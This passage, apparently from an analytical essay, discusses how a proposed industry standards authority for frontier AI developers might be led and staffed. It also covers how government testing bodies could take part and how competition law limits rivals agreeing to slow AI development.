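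A candidate list with officials from both parties fits Tallberg's prediction that negotiators who elect a chair choose a moderate. The companies may also want the organization to survive the next change of government. An outside leader has no model of their own to protect, so each company might tell them in confidence what it would accept. But the companies would presumably appoint this leader and fund the organization, so the leader would find it hard to impose terms that one of them strongly opposed.

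The comparison with FINRA is weakest at this point. Stockbrokers can't ignore FINRA, because it licenses them and a federal agency oversees it. The Standards Authority would have neither advantage. Its chief executive could draft and persuade from the start, but could make take-it-or-leave-it offers only if developers needed the authority's certificate to sell their models.

Hassabis may also keep some influence over the text. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National. This might make him a more credible go-between, although he still chairs Google DeepMind.

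Government experts could do part of the drafting. On 12 October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out its view of the challenges developers face. AISI tests models from several companies and can propose methods that no rival developer wrote, which latecomers might find easier to accept. However, AISI would have no vote, and it depends on developers for access to their models. Fladgate reports that in September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release.

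The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members of the working group worried that the center lacked the resources to test the most complex models, and some wanted to add to its tests. It is still undecided how the authority and the center would divide the testing.

### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law, since customers normally benefit when companies compete to improve their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that they were asking for barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. The Indian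 Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic directly.

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about the need for a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies could talk about safety without one. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for this, and cited an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

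The two companies may have had different agreements in mind. Common tests and incident reports are probably easier to defend than a joint limit on how fast anyone may develop new models. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration was unsympathetic.

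This dispute limits what a coordinator can offer. In the bargaining models, the coordinator can win over a reluctant developer with a payment or a concession on another issue. But if a company that is ahead paid a rival to delay an AI model, regulators would have good reason to suspect collusion, whatever the safety benefit. The three founders may therefore have to bargain over tests, audits and reporting alone, with fewer ways to compensate whoever loses most. Meeting a neutral coordinator separately might not solve this, because competitors can also collude through an intermediary.

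Although the government has no seat in the working group, competition law also gives it something close to a veto over limits on pace. Ferguson seems unlikely to give that up for little in return. In August, before the argument about waivers began, he called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their near-weekly releases as a sign of health, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. An agreement to limit the pace of frontier development would probably make those releases less frequent, and so remove the evidence that had reassured him.
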